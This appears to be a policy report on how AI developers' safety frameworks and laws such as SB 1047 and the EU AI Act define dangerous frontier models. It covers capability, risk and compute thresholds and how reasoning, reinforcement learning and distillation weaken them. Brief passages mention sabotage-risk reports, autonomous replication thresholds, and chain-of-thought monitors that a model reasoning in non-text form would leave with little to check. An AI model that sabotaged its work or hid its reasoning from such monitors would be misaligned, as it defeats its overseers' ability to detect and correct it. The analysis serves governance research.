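For OpenAI, a fifth of the time means about four weeks for an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3. Anthropic illustrates its own measure, a doubling of the rate of progress, using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer triples its compute in a normal year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means growth of about 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

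The companies also require different evidence. Google's pace threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development and has sped up progress as a result. Anthropic's applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Only Anthropic's threshold can be met by a forecast, so two laboratories with identical evidence could reach different conclusions. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and noted that humans remained involved even where models had automated parts of the work. The next month, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

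### Neutral wording with ties to present systems

These thresholds are architecture-neutral because they describe only a model's effects. None mentions transformers, parameter counts or a minimum amount of training compute. A spiking neural network that guided a novice through making a known pathogen would meet OpenAI's High threshold just as a transformer would.

The definitions have also remained usable through one large change in training. When OpenAI published Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". Releases became more frequent, so the company wanted tests that it could run more often. It changed its testing schedule but did not need to name reasoning models in its definitions. The parts of the frameworks that depend on present systems are the baselines,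 the rules for retesting and the safeguards.

#### Baselines from the past

A fixed baseline prevents the standard from rising with each new product. If every model helps a novice slightly more than the one before, testers who compare each model only with its predecessor might never find a significant difference, even after ten small increases have added up to a great deal of help. Comparing each model with the tools of 2021 captures the whole increase. Google does much the same by excluding generative AI from its baseline.

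However, the baseline becomes harder to reproduce because search engines, laboratory software and students' training now include AI. A tester in 2030 would have to reconstruct how a novice worked in 2021. The general spread of AI would cause this difficulty even if network design never changed.

Baselines for the pace of research depend more closely on how companies build models today. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest it has seen without significant help from AI, "over at least three model generations". OpenAI refers to the step from o1 to o3. Both companies assume that developers produce distinct models in succession. A system that kept learning after release might improve just as fast without separate generations, so its developer would need another way to measure equal amounts of progress.

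#### When a developer must test again

Anthropic has also used effective compute to decide when to repeat its tests. Under Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, the company carried out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. A developer could reach the fourfold increase by using four times as many operations, or by doubling both the operations and the efficiency of its algorithms. In the second case, raw training compute would only double.

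This measure does not refer to a particular network design, but calculating it requires comparing designs, because someone must estimate how much compute the older method would have needed to match the new model. That is feasible when engineers improve a familiar kind of network step by step. If a new kind of system had abilities that the old one could not reach with any realistic amount of compute, there would be no sensible estimate. The measure also leaves out gains from better scaffolds or longer reasoning during use. The six-month rule would eventually trigger another test even if effective compute had barely risen.

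Anthropic's original policy also called for a sixfold margin of scaling, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company later removed the figure, acknowledging that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer uses effective compute to schedule tests. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

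Google also relies on observed capability. It checks for material improvements when it completes a round of post-training, and runs a fuller assessment if the new abilities could undermine its earlier judgment that the risks were acceptable. This works for models of any design, as long as training happens in rounds that end. Google treats successive versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from "the same foundational training run", a test that would be hard to apply to a system that wasn't produced by a single run.

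#### Safeguards for text and weights

Even when a threshold still identifies the right systems, the precautions it triggers may not suit them. OpenAI's monitors for Astra check the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and trigger a security response that can interrupt risky activity. Google lists similar monitoring as a safeguard it could add to high-risk internal uses. Both safeguards depend on the model reasoning in words that people or other programs can understand. A model that did the same reasoning in internal numbers could have the same abilities and meet the same thresholds, but it would produce little text for these monitors to check.

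The companies' security measures likewise concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights. Google rates its protection on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and recommends level 4 for models that can replace whole research teams. That makes sense if a thief who copies one set of weights acquires most of the capability. Google expects this to be less true of accelerated AI research, which it thinks will come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It therefore recommends only level 3 at its acceleration threshold. An expected change in how people use models thus already affects how much protection Google considers worthwhile.

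### How Anthropic's AI research threshold changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of a model to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a threshold for automated research, which covers models that could significantly advance AI development, and kept the old one as a checkpoint that would prompt further tests. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that the abilities it had described did not require stronger safeguards.

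In March 2025 Anthropic split its new threshold for AI R&D into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Neither level had a simple test, and even the lower one became hard to apply as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic 2026). Because the judgment had become more subjective than the company wanted, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, a precaution meant for models above the threshold. Anthropic had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

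Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Its new threshold referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers were unsure whether this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

In July, Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep AI progress at its previous rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without them. In that case, the tools would have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but nothing suggests that the trend will accelerate further. Anthropic wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, and that it had "proven difficult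 to operationalize".

#### A threshold met by forecast

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

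In a technical description of Claude Mythos 5.2 published on November 9, Anthropic wrote that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's expected progress.

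Counting forecasts as evidence has a clear advantage, because benchmark results can show an acceleration in research only after it has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had not noticed a past acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can do little to check a forecast. The filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish some of the forecasts it saw. This weakens the evidence for the determination, whatever kind of AI the company builds.

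#### Why it changed

Anthropic's stated reasons for rewording this threshold are mostly about measurement. The exception is its 2024 decision to demote autonomous replication, which it made because it had changed its mind about how dangerous that ability was. Anthropic does not cite a new network design in any of its explanations. The measurement problem became urgent as models grew more capable, because a vague threshold causes little trouble while every model is far below it. Anthropic did not reword the threshold in response to meeting it in November, but it did narrow the wording in July, a week before the date on which METR considered a crossing plausible. It gave a conceptual reason for the July change, and the published evidence does not establish whether the earlier wording would have produced a different result.

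The duties attached to the threshold changed for another reason. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Meeting the threshold now commits Anthropic to more security research, closer monitoring of its AI development and, if its public risk report omits important information, an outside review, but does not by itself require the company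 to stop development.

### From capability to acceptable risk

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A model reaches an enabling-capability threshold when it has abilities that could make a severe harm possible. A risk-based threshold comes later and concerns whether the danger is acceptable given the safeguards and circumstances. It is close to what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, though companies usually apply it through argument rather than as a numerical probability.

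Google's framework defines critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google can still release a model that reaches one of these levels if it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and whether competitors already offer similar abilities with weaker protection. If they do, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

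Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but may judge a release against the AI already on the market. Its decision about a model could therefore change because a competitor had released something similar, even if the model's abilities stayed the same. The capability threshold would still apply to a new kind of AI, but whether it restrained anyone would depend partly on what other companies had released.

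### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their voluntary frameworks separate from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic states that its policy is not meant to cover every legal obligation, and that it uses separate documents where the law requires more or something different.

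Developers and lawmakers use similar terms for different levels of harm. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. In California's law, the term covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore present a catastrophic risk under California law but fall far short of the harm OpenAI's thresholds address.

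Separate documents probably also make the voluntary policies easier to change. Anthropic revised its policy four times between the start of April and early July 2026, and one revision changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A company that used one document for both purposes would have to check each such change against the wording of several laws.

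## What does a definition lose as it becomes more general?

General wording covers more kinds of AI and usually lasts longer, but it is harder to apply. Lawyers have debated this trade-off for decades, mostly in areas other than AI. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, for example, depends on whether a model would "significantly help" someone make one. Anthropic decides what that means, but a law that imposes fines needs clearer wording.

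### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to create, because someone has to work out the right number. Standards take more effort to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable. People are also more likely to do what the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires.

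A rule is most worth the effort of drafting when many people will apply it many times. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so officials could judge each one separately instead of relying on a rule. But a training run can cost $100 million or more, so a company will want to know its duties before it spends the money.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a simple rule. The European Union's "high-impact capabilities" is a simple standard, to which the criteria in Annex XIII add detail. Rules are often criticised for errors that come partly from simplicity, such as covering harmless cases and missing harmful ones, and lawmakers can reduce these errors by adding conditions. Executive Order 14110 did this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. But lawmakers can only write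 conditions for cases they foresee. When a new kind of AI appears, a standard has the advantage because whoever applies it can examine the system first.

### Technology-neutral law

Legislators met a similar problem when they began to regulate the internet, and many adopted "technology neutrality" as a principle. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) observed that its supporters used the term in several different senses, and questioned whether it achieved what legislators wanted. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell describes two senses from a later article by Reed. The first is indifference, where a rule applies equally well to an activity whatever technology people use. The second is non-discrimination, where rules do not favour one technology over another and still work when new ones appear.

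A compute threshold applies in much the same way to any network that runs on ordinary chips, but it can treat equally capable models differently. If two models have the same abilities and one took a tenth of the compute to train, the threshold may cover only the other. The rule then treats training methods differently without naming any.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, concludes that laws should be abstract enough to last but certain enough to follow. The right level of abstraction depends on the law's purpose, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. For frontier AI these considerations conflict, because the technology changes quickly but developers need certainty to plan expensive projects. Koops suggests several compromises, including general statutes with more detailed rules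 beneath them, and mixtures of abstract and concrete rules that lawmakers review periodically.

Rules about results can also be hard to follow. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that any company can understand a standard that requires a certain component, but if the standard specifies only a result, a company may have to guess which technology will achieve it. Small companies find this hardest, so some technology-neutral regulations list technologies that would qualify. Similarly, Executive Order 14110 followed its general description of dangerous performance with three examples.

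General wording does not always cover later technologies. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was meant to define AI in a technology-neutral way, and it regulated AI mainly by intended use. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so lawmakers later widened the law's coverage by adding provisions specific to them. Brad Greenberg, writing about American copyright law, has raised the opposite concern, that broad wording can bind new technologies whose effects legislators never considered.

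### Five ways to define the dangerous models

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has proposed requirements for legal definitions in AI regulation. A definition should cover all the cases that need regulation and no others. It should be precise enough to settle whether a particular system falls within it, yet flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. The people it binds should be able to understand it and apply it easily. Schuett argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not meet these requirements, and that laws should instead describe the main sources of risk, such as particular techniques, applications or capabilities.

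No definition is likely to meet all these requirements equally well. A number is more precise and easier to use than a general description, but less flexible. The table compares five kinds of definition on four practical questions.

| Defined by | Usable before training? | Would two assessors agree? | How could a developer game it? | How long is it likely to last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, such as training compute | Yes, from an estimate | Mostly, once they agree what to count | Stay just below the limit, or use a method that needs less compute | A few years, unless someone updates the number |
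| Capability | Only as a forecast | Usually on a fixed test, often not on a general description | Make little effort to bring out the model's full ability | Long, although individual tests wear out |
| Risk | Only as a forecast | Rarely | Choose favourable assumptions | Long |
| Novelty to the regulator | Partly | Only if an official keeps a list or decides each case | Present a new model as a version of an old one | Long, because the category changes with the regulator's knowledge |
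| Deployment, such as number of users | Only as a forecast | Yes, if they have the usage records | Divide users among several products | Long, but it reveals little about danger by itself |

#### Inputs

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* regards training compute as the most reliable of the measurable inputs, partly because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. Parameter count and training data size could serve as backups, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that outsiders without access to the data cannot verify its size.

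A hardware measure can quickly become outdated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon became so fast that the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* says the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years afterwards.

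#### Capability and risk

A law based on capability can specify a test and a passing score, or it can describe the ability in general terms and leave others to interpret it. Assessors are more likely to agree about a specified test. But developers can train their models to do well or badly on it, and models may soon score so well that the results no longer distinguish between them. *Legal Considerations* suggests putting specific tests in regulations, which an agency can revise, and general descriptions in statutes.

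A definition based on risk could exclude a very capable model that its developer had shown to be safe. It would also require the most judgment, and two careful assessors could reach different answers from the same test results.

#### Novelty

A definition can also cover models that regulators do not yet understand. The American law on toxic substances treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new, whether or not it is dangerous. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a similar definition of frontier models could address unfamiliar risks separately from known ones. Models would leave the category once regulators understood them well enough.

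The comparison with chemicals is limited because a developer can change a model's abilities with a few days of fine-tuning, whereas a chemical has a fixed composition that an official can check against a list. Someone would have to decide how large a change makes a model new. Regulators might also come to understand a model well and conclude that it is dangerous. Removing it from the category would then make sense only if another rule applied to it.

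#### Deployment

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A threshold based on users suits harms that grow with their number. It suits weapons and cyberattacks less well, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. Developers who publish their model's weights may not know how many people use it.

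*The California Report* cites an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that a policy may fail through "widespread null compliance" if companies alone decide whether it covers them. General definitions are probably more vulnerable to this than numerical ones, because they give a company more ways to conclude in good faith that its model isn't covered.

### How SB 1047 changed direction

The drafts of California's SB 1047 show how much one clause can change which models a law fails to cover. Before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, the legislature replaced a clause that extended its coverage with one that restricted it. *Legal Considerations* reproduces both versions.

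The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also had an equivalence clause, which extends a definition to models that perform as well as those above the stated threshold. This clause applied to a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance would be compared on benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models.

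This clause accounted for better algorithms. Suppose training methods became three times as efficient each year. By 2026, a developer could match the 2024 model with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1×10^25 operations, and the bill would still cover the new model. A developer could apply the clause before training because it referred to expected performance. The comparison stayed fixed at 2024, so a model would not leave the category when better ones appeared.

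But the clause would have been difficult to apply. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok 3, released in February 2025. When the drafters chose this standard of comparison, nobody could test it. Experts might have disagreed about how well such a model would perform, or about which benchmarks were in common use. Because those benchmarks measured general performance, a model that was good only at designing pathogens could also have fallen outside the clause.

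After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the equivalence clause. Until 2027, it would have covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. It would also have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but not the dollar amounts.

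In the May version, a model needed to meet only one condition, so the equivalence clause could only add models to the category. Legislators used it to cover efficient models that the compute threshold would miss. In the final version, a newly trained model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, so the cost floor could only remove models. This protected developers of cheap models that the compute threshold alone would have covered.

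The May text would have covered two hypothetical models, both trained in 2026, that the final text would have excluded. The first uses 2×10^25 operations but, with the same yearly gains in efficiency, performs like a 2024 model trained with 1.8×10^26. The second uses 2×10^26 operations at 40 cents per 10^18, so its training costs $80 million.

The cost floor would also have limited the agency's power to correct the definition, because only the legislature could have changed the floor. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations to include more efficient models, then at one dollar per 10^18 operations, the floor would still have excluded any new model trained with fewer than 10^26.

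The cost floor had advantages. Start-ups and universities could be confident that the law would not affect them, since few could spend $100 million on training, and a developer could check the amount against its bills. But a model does not become less dangerous when computing becomes cheaper. If anything, more people can then afford to train one like it.

### Thresholds that move with the best models

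The May version of SB 1047 compared models with a fixed point in 2024. A relative threshold instead compares them with the best models at the time. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. They compare this with the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum counts only deployed models, so a stronger model that a company keeps to itself does not raise the standard.

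Relative thresholds respond to gains from any source, whether a new network design, a better training method or more compute. They also keep the category from filling up with older models. Maldonado objects to fixed compute thresholds partly because the 10^26 limit was meant for a handful of models, but the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

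The drawback is that a model can leave the category without becoming less dangerous, as with the EU's "high-impact capabilities". Suppose the best model scores 100 on a general test and the best model a year earlier scored 90. A model that scores 95 is within a year of the state of the art. If the leading score reaches 110 a year later, the lower limit rises from 90 to 100 and the same model falls outside the category.

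Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the category also depends on the pace of progress. If the leading score had risen from 98 to 100 over the year, only models in that range would qualify, whereas a rise from 70 to 100 would include many more. The definition also misses specialised systems that have dangerous abilities but do poorly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that the rules would cover a system that met any one of them.

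A model may pose less danger than it did a year earlier if software companies have repaired the flaws it can exploit, and that can be a good reason for it to leave the category. But a relative threshold does not measure those repairs. The model leaves because another company has released a better one, which could happen before anyone has repaired those flaws.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and to update it regularly. Maldonado also wants the category to include relatively few models. These aims could conflict. If 200 models could help someone make a biological weapon, a definition based on that danger would have to cover all 200. A small, regularly updated category makes more sense for deciding which unfamiliar models regulators should study first.

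### What experts wanted in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of an intergovernmental economic organisation, asked experts about these choices in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, 268 from OECD.AI's expert network and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from -2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Every question was optional, so the number of answers varied.

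| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be "future-proof" | 1.47 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use capabilities together with adequate safeguards | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should use estimates of risk | 1.07 |
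| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |

The respondents preferred capability thresholds to compute thresholds, but they agreed that current tests made capability thresholds hard to use. Their highest-rated requirement was verification by outsiders, which is difficult when the test is unreliable. They disagreed more about using compute than about any other statement in the survey. When asked whether compute should be used to identify systems for closer examination, respondents from companies gave a mean rating of -0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79.

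The high score for "future-proof" supports regular revision more than it supports general definitions, because the term in the survey meant thresholds that people update frequently, not thresholds whose wording survives technological change. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds were a good way to govern AI, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that they were.

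A separate public consultation drew 45 participants. Most of those who discussed compute thresholds wanted to combine them with other thresholds, and 14 worried that compute thresholds would quickly become outdated. Some also doubted that risk thresholds were practical, because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### Choosing between a crude number and a general standard

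A crude number is easiest to justify when the duty it triggers is light. If a developer above 10^26 operations only has to publish a report and notify the government, mistakenly including a harmless model does little harm. The developer also knows whether the duty applies before training starts, and officials have little opportunity to favour one company over another. Lawmakers can correct some of the errors a crude number causes. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting officials with technical knowledge grant rapid exemptions, which would help harmless models above the limit but would not bring in dangerous models below it.

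A general standard makes more sense when only a few companies are involved and the technology is changing quickly. Those companies know more about their models than a regulator does, and they can afford lawyers to interpret an imprecise law. They can also aim to stay just under a numerical limit. A company that stops training at 9.9×10^25 operations has complied with a limit of 10^26 even if it knows its model is dangerous, but a duty to control dangerous capabilities would still apply to it.

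Internet law offers some evidence that general wording can last. American and European laws on the liability of online services describe functions, such as hosting other people's material, instead of listing kinds of companies. The Jotwell review notes that this left courts to decide hard cases about file-sharing services and search engines, but says the approach has been somewhat durable.

Those courts could work out what the law meant over many disputes, most of which arose after a harm that money could compensate. The first case involving a biological weapon might come after thousands of deaths. A general standard for dangerous AI therefore needs someone with the expertise and authority to apply it before a system is released.

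## Why does training compute lose its link to capability?

Lawmakers chose training compute because a developer knows it before anyone can test the model, and because for several years it predicted the model's capabilities fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that whoever rents out the chips can confirm how much the developer used them without seeing the model or its data, and that training cost rises with compute. It puts the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and 10^25 at about $7 million, so a threshold at either level spares most universities and start-ups.

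The link between training compute and capability is based on scaling laws. Researchers found that as developers use more compute, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a fairly smooth curve. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at other tasks. Loss is therefore one of several links between compute and risk, and Heim and Koessler accept that all of them are imperfect.

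For a given network design and training algorithm, less compute means a worse model, so they also argue that a developer cannot easily cheat. But developers keep changing the algorithm and have found ways to add ability that the scaling laws never described.

### How to estimate the total

Written as a formula, the design-based estimate in the European guidelines is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. When the network processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six.

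A model with 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. This model's true total could be above or below the threshold, anywhere from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25.

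The word "active" matters because many models now send each token through only part of the network. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). Putting the larger number into the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23. The Commission avoids the problem by offering the formula only for "dense" transformers, in which every parameter is active.

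The formula leaves out how good the data is, how well the algorithm learns from it, and what people do with the model after training. Changes in any of these can raise capability while C stays the same or falls.

### Better algorithms

In the SB 1047 example, training is assumed to become three times as efficient every year, so an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. After a third year it would take about 3.7 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. After two years, the same ability would still take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency only doubled each year, but 4 × 10^24 if it rose fivefold each year.

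Cheaper chips add to the effect. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued alongside the assumed tripling, matching a model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $4 million two years later. Many more organisations could afford that, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover none of them.

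In a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI's main concern is that developers now improve capability through several kinds of computation, each with a different return, so no single adjustment to the training compute threshold can correct for all of them. Epoch AI accepts that lowering the threshold every year or so would work if better pretraining algorithms were the only change.

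### Reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimates that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the compute used to train a model. Developers have since begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason.

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. The extra training that produced o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI thinks using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. But o1 also reasons for longer before it answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra training.

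R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a cleaner example. It scored 10 percent on a mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A rule that adds the two amounts would record only a 20 percent increase in training compute, despite the large gain in capability.

The return on compute isn't always so high. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4, about 10^26 FLOP, without an obviously large improvement. Simply adding up training compute can therefore understate one model's capability and overstate another's.

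Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, for three reasons: the scaling laws describe only pretraining, later training used little compute, and measuring it for every modified version would be a burden. In 2024, later training usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest language-model case they knew of. The Grok 4 figures made the second reason out of date within about a year. The third still applies to small firms that adapt other companies' models.

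### Longer reasoning

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained through games against itself, shows how much a trained model can gain from computation during use. Ord gives its rating as 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before playing, and 3,055 when the network chose a move immediately. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. The network had the same training compute in both cases, so a threshold based on training compute could not separate play at the level of a strong professional from play far beyond any human's.

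Language models also do better when they reason for longer, and this takes little compute compared with training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since the model is not learning from it. If the model with 10^11 parameters wrote 10 million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it would use about 2 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of its training compute. A company could not afford that for every customer, but someone who wanted help with a weapon might need only a few very good answers. Ord makes this point about misuse, and it is probably the most serious way inference weakens a threshold.

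Several people have estimated how much training compute a developer can save this way. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives separate figures for mathematics and coding, where answers are easier to check.

| Estimate | Increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, from earlier work at Epoch AI | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
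| Pistillo and Villalobos, in general | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | About 25 times, measured in tokens | 10 times |

Ord illustrates the danger with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained on 10^27. In this example, inference replaces training compute more efficiently than Pistillo and Villalobos found over such a long range, even for mathematics and coding. Ord also acknowledges that performance often stops improving after inference increases by a few orders of magnitude.

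Ruiloba Portilla tested the worry on public benchmark results. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, but the work may not represent MIRI's views. In every period examined, extra tokens improved scores less and less, and models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

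These results call for caution. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. A token from a smaller model also usually takes fewer operations, so making up for lower training compute may take less extra inference compute than either figure suggests. The tests mostly cover science and mathematics, and there are few results for each combination of training compute and tokens.

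The trade-off between training compute and reasoning also varies by task. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about nine times as much compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional reasoning on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit most on harder and longer tasks, which is reassuring if dangerous tasks are also hard and long. But models have generally become able to use more tokens before their scores level off, so a limit measured in 2025 may not hold for later models.

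### Distillation and reused models

A student model can inherit ability that its own training compute does not reflect. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for up to a tenfold reduction in training compute when a developer builds on an existing model. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25, twice the European threshold.

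Developers can also enlarge a trained network instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute by the same paper's estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

Developers can combine distillation with longer reasoning. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned to predict the moves its own search had found. Ord thinks the method might work for language models but notes that it could stall early, and in 2025 no laboratory was known to have succeeded with it.

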